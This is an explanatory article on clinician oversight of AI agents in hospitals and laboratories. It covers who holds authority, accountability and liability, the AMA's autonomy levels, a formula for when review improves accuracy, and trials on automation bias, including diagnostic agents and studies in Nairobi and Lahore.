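# Human oversight of AI agents in clinics and laboratories: who owns the decision when the model and the clinician disagree

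## What does keeping a human in the loop mean?

Human oversight of AI in medicine and laboratory science means that a person checks what an AI system recommends or does and has the power to change it. Hospitals use these systems to read scans, draft notes and suggest treatments, and laboratories use them to plan experiments and run instruments. Most rules and professional codes keep a clinician or scientist responsible for approving the result. This is usually called keeping a *human in the loop*, and it means that an AI output takes effect only after a person approves it. Requiring approval establishes who authorizes an action, but not who must explain it afterwards or who pays if it harms someone.

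### Three senses of owning a decision

Suppose software flags a chest scan as abnormal and draws a box around a shadow in the left lung. The radiologist takes the shadow for an old scar and reports the scan as normal. Her report is an *override*, a person's decision to act against the AI's recommendation or to stop its action. Eight months later the patient has a tumour where the box was. Whose decision it was depends on what the person asking wants to know.

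The radiologist held *decision authority*, the recognised power to settle what will be done in a case, while the software could only flag scans. The American Medical Association (AMA), a national professional body for US physicians, wants them to keep this authority. Its policy of June 2026 requires that clinical AI tools work at the direction of the treating physician, according to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*. Local rules can still shift this authority. If a hospital sends every flagged scan to a second radiologist, the first can no longer close the case alone.

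*Accountability* is the duty to explain a decision and answer for it, and the radiologist shares it with the hospital. She owes the patient an account of why she discounted the flag. The hospital owes a different account because it is the *deployer*, the organisation that put the system to use, and it ought to know how often the software is right on its own patients. Many hospitals may not know this. Harvard health-law professor I. Glenn Cohen said in Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* (2026) that regulation of medical AI has so far been mostly internal, that hospital systems differ in how they validate and monitor it, and that some cannot afford to do so.

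*Liability*, the legal obligation to compensate for harm, may fall somewhere else again. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) describes current US malpractice law as a double bind in which physicians bear responsibility both when they follow harmful AI advice and when they ignore helpful advice. The radiologist did the latter. On 9 November 2026, AMA delegates voted to seek laws that protect physicians who decline to follow an AI recommendation and make the vendor, manufacturer or distributor liable for defective products, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. Vesti.ru's *В США медики требуют защитить их от судебных исков за ошибки ИИ*, a Russian summary of Axios's coverage, also lists institutions that require their staff to use the tools among the parties that would be liable.

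In the scan case, that policy would shield the radiologist from at least the claims based on her ignoring the flag. The vendor would owe nothing, because its product was right. The odd result is that the radiologist would have had the authority to decide and would still owe the explanation, but possibly nobody would owe the patient money.

On 13 October 2026 the AMA released a non-binding framework for clinical AI agents. As summarised in Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, it treats what the AI may do, and under whose oversight, separately from who is responsible for the outcome. Providers are to assign accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. On that test, the radiologist, the hospital and the vendor would each carry some accountability.

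### What makes a system an agent

The software in the scan example produced one output and stopped. Software that calculates a risk score does the same, and a person decides what to do with the number. An *AI agent*, by contrast, is a system that plans and carries out several steps with software or equipment.

Dinc and Ardic, in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, split this ability into planning, action, reflection and memory. Their example is an agent whose goal is to optimise a patient's anticoagulation, the drug treatment that prevents blood clots. The agent breaks the goal into steps (planning), then retrieves the guidelines, assesses the bleeding risk, checks for drug interactions and recommends a monitoring schedule (action). It also looks for missing data or inconsistencies that a clinician should review (reflection), and carries earlier decisions and results forward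 to the next encounter (memory). A laboratory agent might choose a set of concentrations, write the instructions for a pipetting robot, read the results off an instrument and choose again.

This changes what a reviewer has to check. A radiologist can compare a flag with the scan it came from. A physician who approves an anticoagulation plan sees only the last of several steps, and if the agent pulled an outdated kidney result at the second step, the plan may still look sensible. Errors can also build up from step to step. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with medical systems made up of several agents. Agents that rarely invented information when tested alone did so at rates approaching 14% once researchers joined them into a pipeline, because earlier mistakes led later agents to fabricate information.

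An agent can also directly write to a patient's record or change a machine's settings. Dinc and Ardic therefore propose limiting agents to a predefined set of actions and requiring explicit human approval for high-impact ones. Their article is a viewpoint and does not test a system. The proposal also depends heavily on whoever decides which actions count as high-impact.

### Four arrangements

Hospitals and laboratories can divide work between a person and a machine in roughly four ways. To tell them apart, it helps to ask what happens if the person does nothing.

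**The AI advises.** Nothing happens unless a person acts. In WBUR's *What the next generation of doctors needs to know about AI* (2025), Raja-Elie Abdulnour, an intensive-care physician in Boston, described a ventilated patient who tested positive for streptococcal pneumonia. His team wanted to switch to a narrow antibiotic. Abdulnour remembered that the same patient had had the same result a few months earlier, and wondered whether the test was picking up the old infection. He asked OpenEvidence, a program that searches the medical literature, and it answered that a false positive was possible and gave sources. He read the whole answer, checked the references and kept the patient on broad antibiotics. Later testing supported his decision. The laboratory equivalent is software that suggests the next reagent concentration to a chemist, who then sets up the run herself. In both cases the person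 sees a suggestion and any reasons given for it, and is free to ignore them.

**The AI acts after approval.** This is the strict sense of "human in the loop." Aránguiz Dias and colleagues interviewed a professor of biomedical engineering who described an assistant for programming deep brain stimulators, implants that send electrical pulses into the brain. The assistant cuts the clinician's time per patient from fifteen minutes to five, and the clinician reviews its changes before they take effect. In a laboratory, an agent might write the protocol for a liquid-handling robot, and a technician would check the volumes before pressing start. The person sees the whole proposed action beforehand and can edit or refuse it. The evidence on whether this kind of review improves decisions is less reassuring than the arrangement suggests.

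**The AI acts within preset limits.** Under *bounded autonomy*, the AI may act without case-by-case approval inside limits that people set beforehand, and each action goes ahead unless somebody stops it. Software might adjust an insulin infusion between minimum and maximum rates that a physician chose, while a nurse watches the glucose readings and can switch to manual control. In a *self-driving laboratory*, software chooses experiments, robots run them, and the results guide the next choice. A chemist would set the permitted reagents, the maximum temperature and the number of runs. The nurse and the chemist are *on the loop*, which means they watch the AI as it acts and can stop it. They see readings, alarms and a running record, mostly after each step has happened. Much of the human decision-making takes place earlier, when someone sets the limits.

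**The AI acts without routine review.** Nobody looks at the individual case unless something goes wrong. An algorithm might read a heart-rhythm recording and send the finding straight to the chart, or interpret a panel of blood tests and release the result from the laboratory. US hospitals may soon be able to bill for this. The National Law Review's *American Medical Association's New AI Billing Codes Draw Nursing Opposition* describes an AMA proposal to cover algorithmic readings of images, laboratory panels and heart rhythms that involve no physician at the point of care. People see a sample of past cases, error reports and the *audit trail*, a record of what the AI saw, proposed and did and of what people approved or changed. They can withdraw the system, but they cannot stop an individual result because they don't see it before it goes out.

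The second and third arrangements are easy to confuse, as the AMA's classification of medical software shows. The AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026, guides the wording of US health care billing codes. It calls software *assistive* if it supplies clinically relevant data without deriving a score or classification, *augmentative* if it derives one but draws no conclusion, and *autonomous* if it produces an interpretation by itself. Autonomous software has three levels. At Level I, a physician must use judgement to implement or reject the recommendation. At Level II, the software must allow a reasonable opportunity to cancel an action before it happens, for instance through an alert. At Level III, the software starts the action, which continues until a physician intervenes.

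Level I and Level II differ in what happens when the physician doesn't respond. If the alert reaches a physician who is operating and can't answer it, the patient's treatment stays the same at Level I but changes at Level II. A hospital could truthfully say in both cases that a physician was able to prevent the action, but only the Level I system has a human in the loop in the strict sense.

The AMA's positions on AI autonomy are in tension. In May 2026, its coding panel refined three levels of autonomy. In June, the AMA adopted the principle that AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker. Its October framework then allowed for AI to gain clinical authority through evidence. These positions don't strictly contradict each other, since a billing vocabulary has to describe whatever products come before the panel. But "physician oversight" in an AMA document can mean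 either approving every action or reviewing performance over many actions.

### How much autonomy healthcare agents have

Vendors describe their agents as independent actors. To find out what these systems do in practice, Aránguiz Dias and colleagues, based mostly at Stanford University, interviewed 20 people in the United States between August and December 2025. They included developers, people who fit AI systems into clinical work, and clinical users. The video interviews lasted 45 to 60 minutes each. The team used grounded theory, a method in which researchers build categories from the transcripts instead of testing a preset hypothesis, and stopped recruiting when further interviews produced no substantively new categories.

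Nearly every participant said that current systems need continuing human oversight, above all for diagnosis and other high-stakes decisions. One researcher in clinical AI called them "0% autonomous". The agents that participants considered workable did paperwork, such as visit notes, billing, scheduling and prior authorisation requests to insurers, or offered decision support that a clinician had to approve. Some participants were nervous even about the paperwork. The head of a healthcare AI start-up warned that if software wrote patient histories into permanent records without anyone checking them, it would, over enough patients, make errors that severely affected lives.

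Participants attributed this only partly to weak technology. The engineer who described the brain-stimulation assistant said that a surgeon may not trust a tool because the surgeon is "on the hook" for the outcome. So the three senses of ownership, though separate in principle, reinforce each other, since clinicians keep the authority partly because they carry the liability.

Participants also disagreed about what an agent is. Developers spoke of planning, memory and tool use, while clinical users usually meant an automated workflow with fixed steps. A professor of medicine joked that in 2025 people promised agents would do whatever language models could not do in 2024, and in 2026 they promised "agentic systems" would do whatever agents could not do in 2025. According to the study, the disagreement matters for accountability because it lets each party place responsibility elsewhere. The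 developer can say the product is only a tool, and the hospital can point to the vendor's marketing.

The finding on autonomy is a credible account of how informed insiders saw the field in late 2025, but it is weak evidence about which systems exist. The twenty participants knew of no autonomous system, but one could exist without their knowledge. The study is a preprint based on participants' reports, not on observation of systems at work. Most participants came from academic medical centres, technology companies or research institutions, and the participant list identifies only two as clinical end users, a nurse practitioner and a medical student.

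The study's claim that fully autonomous systems do not exist in clinical settings also needs qualifying. By mid-2026 Utah was piloting autonomous prescribing, according to *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026), an account of the AMA's June meeting. The National Law Review reports that the AMA's coding panel devised its billing proposal because it was receiving more applications for services that depend entirely on algorithms. Many of those services would be single-step readers rather than agents, so the narrower claim about agents that reason through a case alone mostly holds.

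### How many clinicians use AI

The best-known recent figure for physicians' use of AI comes from the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which drew responses from 1,692 US physicians between 15 January and 2 February. The AMA (2026) announced that 81% of physicians use AI in their practices, more than double the 38% of 2023. However, only 72% of the 1,342 physicians who answered the question named at least one use of AI in their practice. The other 9% were unsure which AI uses their practice offered. The 2023 survey did not include that option, so the fairer comparison is between 72% and 38%, which is still nearly double.

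What physicians use AI for matters more here than how many use it:

| Use in the physician's own practice | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Drafting discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Documenting billing codes, charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Chart summaries | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
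| Translation | 14% | 18% |
| Assistive diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

These are self-reports, and they do not record who checked the output. The uses are mostly advice or drafting, which a physician can ignore or correct before anything reaches the patient. Only about one physician in six reported using AI to help with diagnosis, which is where the radiologist disagreed with the flag. For the rest, a disagreement with the software is more likely to concern a line in a note or a summary that left something out. Physicians are still uneasy about who would be blamed. Asked to rank seven regulatory changes that would make them trust and adopt AI, they put clear liability frameworks highest on average, and 31% ranked them first.

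## Why keep a clinician's review, and does it improve decisions?

The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them (Toro-Tobon, 2026, *Clinician in the loop*). The usual argument for this is that a clinician will catch the software's mistakes. Some of the other reasons to involve a clinician would still hold even if review made diagnoses slightly worse.

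### Four arguments for review

Clinicians often have information that the model lacks. In Nairobi, a clinical officer named Njeri, who sees patients on her own much as a nurse practitioner does, listened to an infant's chest and heard a murmur that can indicate a congenital heart defect. A specialist later confirmed the defect. Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that she would have missed it on any other day, and she credited an AI tool that double-checks her work. But the tool analyses only what a clinician types into the record, so it could not have detected the murmur. The case is a good argument for having a clinician examine the patient, but it supports having her review the software's output only when she knows something that she has not entered in the record.

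A clinician may also notice that a patient is unlike the people whose records trained the model. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), who ran a trial of Njeri's tool, make this point in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Most training data for language models come from high-income countries, so the models may be poorly suited to the diseases, record-keeping and resources of a Kenyan clinic. A clinician who treats malaria every week might well notice when a model underrates it. Her review is less likely to help when the patient is also unlike those she usually treats.

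The patient's wishes are another reason to keep a clinician's review. Rajiva Gupta, a hospital physician in India, argues in Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* that automating diagnosis cannot settle whether a treatment is affordable, tolerable or wanted. Toro-Tobon describes an endocrinologist who sees a thyroid nodule as a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Suppose the patient is 88 and frail, and would refuse surgery whatever a biopsy found. The best decision may then be to do nothing, even if the software is right about the nodule.

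Finally, a clinician can give reasons and answer for them. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* counts accountability among the human contributions to a team, because an AI system lacks values of its own and cannot bear responsibility. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* that a language model's written rationale may leave out the findings that led to its decision. People's explanations can be incomplete too, but a patient can question a clinician, and a hospital or professional board can hold her responsible for what she said.

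If the arguments from missing information and unfamiliar patients are sound, a clinician and a model together should be right more often than the model alone, which a trial can test. The arguments from patients' wishes and accountability hold even if accuracy falls a little, but they don't by themselves justify letting the clinician overrule a diagnosis. That requires the claim about accuracy, because a clinician could accept the software's diagnosis every time and still ask the patient which treatment she wants, then explain the choice.

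### When review raises accuracy

Let *p* be the model's accuracy, the share of cases it gets right without help. Let *c* be the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *a* the share of its correct answers that the reviewer spoils by changing them to something wrong. After review, the correct answers are the ones the model got right and the reviewer left alone, plus the ones the model got wrong and the reviewer fixed:

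joint accuracy = *p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*c*

Review therefore helps only if (1 − *p*)*c*, the errors corrected, is greater than *pa*, the correct answers spoiled.

Take a reviewer who corrects 40% of the model's errors (*c* = 0.40) and spoils only 5% of its correct answers (*a* = 0.05). Over 10,000 cases, she would do the following:

| Model's accuracy | Errors corrected | Correct answers spoiled | Joint accuracy |
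|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 800 | 400 | 0.84 |
| 0.90 | 400 | 450 | 0.895 |
| 0.95 | 200 | 475 | 0.9225 |

The clinician is equally skilled in every row, but as the model improves, she has fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to spoil. Above an accuracy of about 89%, she spoils more answers than she corrects. Rearranging the condition shows that *c*/*a* must exceed *p*/(1 − *p*) for her review to help. With a model that is 80% accurate, she must be more than four times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. At 90% she must be more than nine times as likely, and at 95% more than nineteen times.

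In practice *a* and *c* probably change with *p*. The errors that remain in a better model may be harder to spot, which would lower *c*. A reviewer who comes to trust the model will also change fewer answers, right or wrong, and in extreme automation bias (accepting recommendations without enough checking) both *a* and *c* fall towards zero. Her review then has no effect on accuracy, though it still delays the decision and puts her signature on it.

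The formula also treats all errors as equally bad, although some harm patients much more than others. Suppose the model is 90% accurate, so that the reviewer corrects 400 errors and changes 450 correct answers to wrong ones. Suppose also that the errors she corrects are missed blood clots in the lung, that the errors she introduces lead to unnecessary nights in hospital, and that a missed clot is ten times as harmful as an unnecessary night. If an unnecessary night counts as one unit of harm, her review prevents 4,000 units and causes 450. Patients are far better off, even though accuracy falls by half a percentage point.

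Review can also increase harm while improving accuracy. With the 80% model, the clinician corrects 800 errors and spoils 400 correct answers. But if she is mostly cancelling unnecessary admissions, and her mistakes send home people who have clots, at ten times the harm per case, then she prevents 800 units of harm and causes 4,000. A hospital that knows only the joint accuracy of clinician and model can't judge how review affects patients. It also needs to know how many errors she corrects, how many correct answers she spoils, and the average harm from each kind of mistake, so that it can compare the total harm prevented with the total caused.

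### Clinicians and AI together

Much of the research compares clinicians who have AI with clinicians who don't, which shows whether AI improves clinicians' decisions. To learn whether a clinician's review improves on the AI's decisions, a study also needs to test the AI alone.

Liu and colleagues pooled 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, which describes their meta-analysis, AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but fewer teams than expected beat both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Teams did better when the clinician considered the AI's output alongside her own assessment than when one handed over to the other. This raises a concern about human-in-the-loop approval, which often works as a hand-over because the software finishes before the clinician starts. Gupta's column in Hindustan Times, apparently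 about the same analysis, reports that clinicians with AI performed seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, that fewer than half of the teams beat both members working separately, and that some did worse. Both accounts are second-hand, and a newspaper column is weak evidence for the exact figures, but a larger body of research outside medicine has found similar results.

That research is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of 106 experiments on many kinds of task. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* reports that people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a moderate effect, but did worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.23 standard deviations. The shortfall was largest in decision-making tasks. According to the medical reference service epocrates, pairing improved results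 when the people were better than the model and worsened them when the model was better. This roughly fits the formula, since a strong model gives a reviewer little to correct.

*From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial, tested 70 clinicians on diagnostic problems. In the AI-assisted groups, the clinician and a customised version of GPT each assessed the case independently. The software then wrote a synthesis of where they agreed and disagreed, with comments on each view. Clinicians using conventional resources averaged 75%, those who saw the AI's opinion first averaged 85%, and those who gave their own first averaged 82%. The AI alone scored 90%. The gap between the teams and the AI alone was not statistically significant, so the trial doesn't show that adding a clinician worsened the AI's results. But it also gives a hospital no reason to expect that adding one would improve them, even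 with a workflow designed to make disagreements visible.

Other results are more favourable to review. Lam and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that physicians' input improved generative models' diagnoses of complex cases, according to *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions*. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, thirty health professionals rated the medical validity of texts explaining end-of-life care in an intensive care unit. An estimated 85% of the AI drafts that physicians had revised scored 4 or higher, against 65% of the texts by physicians alone and 53% of the unrevised AI drafts. The study used scenarios at one centre. Its task also favours the reviewer more than diagnosis does, because an explanation has no single right answer and a physician can keep a draft's good sentences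 and add what is missing.

*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, a meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues (2026), found that clinicians working with AI did not consistently outperform the AI alone in studies that tested both. Working with AI improved the quality of clinical documents, but factual error rates stayed at roughly 26% to 36%. Wang and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain. So far, AI usually makes clinicians more accurate, but nobody has shown that clinicians reliably improve the accuracy of a good model.

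### How accurate agents are, and what simulated records leave out

Most of these experiments used software that only answers questions. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action), an agent that works inside a simulated hospital record system. MIRA questions a patient by chat, requests examination findings, orders blood tests and scans, makes a diagnosis, and then prescribes drugs, schedules procedures and arranges admission. The patient is a second language model, which answers only from the history recorded by a real patient's doctors. The cases came from MIMIC-IV, a database of records from a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019.

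The team gave 311 of these cases to MIRA and to two groups of physicians, who used the same simulated patient and tools. The cases covered eight diseases, including appendicitis, pneumonia and pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung). MIRA's diagnosis matched the one recorded at discharge in 87.8% of cases. Four board-certified physicians reached 78.1%, and a group of four residents and two board-certified physicians reached 71.1%.

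If 87.8% is the right value for *p*, a reviewer would have to be about seven times as likely to correct one of MIRA's errors as to spoil one of its correct answers. The required ratio varies widely between diseases. On the full set of 574 cases, MIRA diagnosed 146 of 148 appendicitis patients correctly, so a reviewer there would need a ratio of 73 to 1. For pneumonia, MIRA's accuracy was 72.4%, so a ratio of less than 3 to 1 would be enough. The study doesn't show whether physicians would reach either ratio, because it compared MIRA with physicians working separately and so provides a value for *p* but not for *a* or *c*.

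The comparison also removed much of what a clinician might add. Both MIRA and the physicians worked from someone else's written notes of the physical examination and from scan reports with the name of the disease removed, so nobody could notice that a patient looked worse than the notes suggested. The first argument for review depends on clinicians having this kind of private information, so the physicians' 78.1% may understate what they would achieve at a bedside. The interface may also have held them back. Blood tests were not grouped into the usual panels, so users had to choose from 246 separate items, which is easy for software. The board-certified physicians requested 28% of the tests in the original records, while MIRA requested 51%.

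Ferber and colleagues included only patients whose diagnosis on arrival in the emergency department matched the one at discharge. This was sensible because the simulation used test results from the first 24 hours, but it excluded patients whose first diagnosis was wrong, who stand to gain most from a second opinion. The database is also available to credentialed researchers, so the underlying language models might have seen some cases in training. Ferber and colleagues think this unlikely but advise treating the results as a possible upper bound. On the other hand, MIRA's planning tool ran on o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, and a newer model might do better.

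Studies of old records cannot answer some questions about care. A record contains results only for the tests the original doctors ordered. It can show whether a prescription follows the guideline, but not whether the patient would have recovered on it, had a bad reaction or stopped taking it after two days. The simulated patient never refused an operation or asked what it would cost. Alfonso Valencia, a computational biologist in Barcelona, told Science Media Centre Spain that MIRA and a second system published at the same time are research developments, not systems in use in real hospitals. Ferber and colleagues expect early use to centre on narrow, high-volume tasks under explicit physician review.

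A smaller experiment with MIRA shows why the kind of error matters. The team constructed 80 cases of pneumonia or pulmonary embolism and asked a modified version of the agent whether to admit each patient or send them home. It admitted all 38 patients who needed admission and nine of the 42 who could have gone home. A reviewer could at best have spared those nine an unnecessary stay, and each correct admission she overturned would have sent a sick patient home. Reviewing such a cautious agent could therefore raise accuracy and still do harm. However, zero misses in only 38 patients is compatible with a true miss rate of several per cent.

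### Reviewing only the doubtful cases

Hospitals can review only some of an agent's decisions, and confidence scores could help them choose which. Bao and colleagues, several of whom also worked on MIRA, tested an agent called Decision2Care on 546 emergency admissions from the same Boston database. It gives a probability for every option at each step instead of writing text, and those probabilities yield a confidence score for each diagnosis. Its overall accuracy was 86.5%. Accuracy was 98.5% in the 49.3% of cases where it was most confident, which implies about 75% in the remaining cases.

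If the reviewer who corrects 40% of errors and spoils 5% of correct answers checks every case, accuracy rises from 86.5% to about 87.6%. If she checks only the less confident half, it rises to about 89.7%, with half the work. The calculation generously assumes that she performs equally well on easy and hard cases, but the direction of the result doesn't depend much on her exact figures. When answers are almost always right, she has far more chances to spoil one than to correct one.

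The drawback is that nobody sees the mistakes the agent makes with high confidence. Bao and colleagues found four and traced each to a single imaging report. In one, an ultrasound report described the findings as "compatible with acute cholecystitis", an inflamed gallbladder, and the agent treated this as the diagnosis, but the patient's recorded diagnosis was pancreatitis. Bao and colleagues think a clinician would have weighed the report against the history, examination and blood tests. Four errors in about 270 cases may be tolerable if they are mild, but not if one is a missed embolism. The study also used old records, and a hospital would have to check the confidence scores on its own patients before using them to decide which cases go unreviewed.

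### A trial with real patients

Few studies follow patients long enough to see whether they get better. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published between 2015 and October 2025, found that researchers usually measured short-term performance on a task rather than what happened to patients. The trial by Agweyu and colleagues is an exception.

The trial took place in 16 clinics that the company Penda Health runs in and around Nairobi. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma, to work with or without AI Consult, the tool that Njeri used. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, read the notes as the officer typed them, and offered advice on diagnosis and treatment without being asked, which the officer could accept, change or ignore. Between April and July 2025 the trial enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment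 failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish any benefit. The raw and adjusted figures point in opposite directions, probably because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while another contributed 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics than at others, the raw totals mix the effect of the clinic with the effect of the AI. The adjusted estimate therefore deserves more weight, and it suggests that any benefit is modest, with a range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one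 more.

Documented diagnoses and treatment plans did improve with AI. Experts reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits, and the odds that they would rate a diagnosis as appropriate were 74% higher with AI. For treatment plans, the odds were 71% higher. An earlier study at the same company, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool.

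Better diagnoses could have led to similar outcomes for several reasons. Only about 2% of patients in either group had a treatment failure, so better diagnoses could prevent few failures, and the trial was too small to detect a modest change. Fourteen days may also be too short to see the benefit of catching a chronic disease. The tool may also have improved the notes more than the care. The experts rated what clinicians wrote, and the trial found no difference in whether feverish patients received antibiotics correctly or in how often newly diagnosed hypertension led to treatment. More than one of these explanations could be true, and the trial can't separate them.

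The design also reverses the usual order of review, with the clinician making the first assessment and the software checking it. The clinician still makes the final decision. Since no patient was treated by the AI alone, the trial can't show whether the officers' judgement improved on the model's.

The study does give some evidence of how clinicians used their judgement. The expert panel examined 1,000 red alerts, in which the tool flagged something in the notes as wrong or harmful. The panel rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 cases, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered their decision about whether to follow it unjustified in 716 cases. In at least 439 of these, clinicians had wholly or partly set aside advice that the panel rated safe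 and appropriate. The panel was not present at the consultations, and some clinicians may have known something they never wrote down, but this is unlikely to explain all 439 cases.

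## Why do reviewers miss a model's errors, and what helps?

The clinical officers in Nairobi erred mostly by rejecting good advice. In many experiments, clinicians make the opposite mistake and accept wrong advice. Hospitals have to worry about both, because a remedy for one can make the other worse. By the joint-accuracy formula, a doctor who becomes more suspicious of a good model may introduce more errors than she corrects.

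### Accepting bad advice

According to *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, automation bias can lead a clinician to follow incorrect advice (an error of commission) or to fail to act because the software did not prompt her (an error of omission).

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment on errors of commission by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists dropped from 82.3% to 45.5%.

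Sánchez also describes an eye-tracking study of errors of omission, in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, apparently because the absence of a mark reassured them.

Both experiments used far more errors than a working product should make, so they show that clinicians can be misled but not how often this harms patients. Some evidence of harm outside the laboratory comes from a study, cited in *Black Box Warning*, of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

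Reviewers miss errors partly because overriding a model takes more effort than accepting its output. In the thyroid case described by Toro-Tobon and colleagues, the endocrinologist can accept the software's warning and order a biopsy, but to override it she has to document her reasons, reassure the patient and justify doing nothing. A doctor who is running late has an incentive to take the quicker option. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* lists heavy workloads, complex tasks and time pressure among the conditions that make automation bias more likely.

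A paragraph that argues for a diagnosis takes more effort to check than a flag on a scan because, as Sánchez points out, a physician has to do much of the reasoning needed to reach the diagnosis herself. The prose may also sound more certain than is justified, although Sánchez found no study that tested this directly. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that users defer more as outputs become harder to verify, and that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often than others. It also reports that explanations, a popular remedy, do not reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in a wrong recommendation.

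Reviewers probably miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, though the evidence is thin. If software is wrong in one case out of fifty, a clinician who checks everything confirms 49 correct answers for each mistake she finds, and she may reasonably conclude that checking is a waste of time. Experiments can't easily reproduce this, because researchers need many errors to get a result from a few dozen participants, so they include far more than clinicians would see in practice. A radiologist who sees 12 wrong suggestions in an afternoon may become more suspicious than she ever would at work. If so, experiments underestimate the share of errors that clinicians miss.

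Clinicians also defer to people. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. But physicians do not always copy the software's output. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, compared notes written by physicians with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which is good evidence that the physicians were not pasting in the chatbot's assessments. The comparison doesn't show what they did when an assessment was wrong.

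### The Lahore trials

Training is an obvious remedy. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the first of two randomised trials from a group in Lahore, recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half had access to the original recommendations, while for the other half the researchers planted errors in three of the six. Three physicians who did not know the group assignments then scored the participants' diagnoses, the supporting and opposing evidence, and the proposed next steps.

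Physicians with the original advice averaged 84.9%, and those with the flawed advice averaged 73.3%. The raw gap is 11.6 percentage points, and the adjusted gap is 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). As in the Nairobi trial, the adjustment accounts for differences between the groups, which here might include the physicians' experience or the cases they had time to finish. Since the adjustment widened the gap, the physicians who received flawed advice probably had a slight advantage at the start, which would mean the raw gap understates the harm. The flawed advice also affected the diagnosis that physicians ranked first, which was correct in 90.5% of cases with the original advice and 76.1% with the flawed advice.

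The scores are averages over all six cases, but only three included flawed advice. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the group given flawed advice scored about 28 points lower on the cases that included it. The comparison group had good advice on those cases, so the gap combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice. The trial had no group without AI to separate these effects, so it can't show that these physicians would have done better without AI.

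The physicians could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and about 70% in both groups did, according to NEJM Clinician. The flawed advice therefore misled physicians who had chosen to look at it and had learned that it could be wrong. Their training did not fully protect them, but untrained physicians might have done worse. As Sánchez notes, the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

The second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tested a more specific remedy. It gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and again planted errors in three. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, meant to give them realistic expectations, and a signal for each case, made up of a numerical accuracy rating and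 a traffic-light colour. The signal came from averaging the ratings of three language models from different families.

The physicians who had these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), which is a useful improvement, though the true effect could be quite small. The score covers the three correct recommendations as well as the three flawed ones, so the gain already accounts for any good advice that the cues led physicians to reject. The trial tested both cues together, so it doesn't show whether the benchmark figure had any effect. The traffic light seems more likely to have helped, since it shows a physician where to spend her time.

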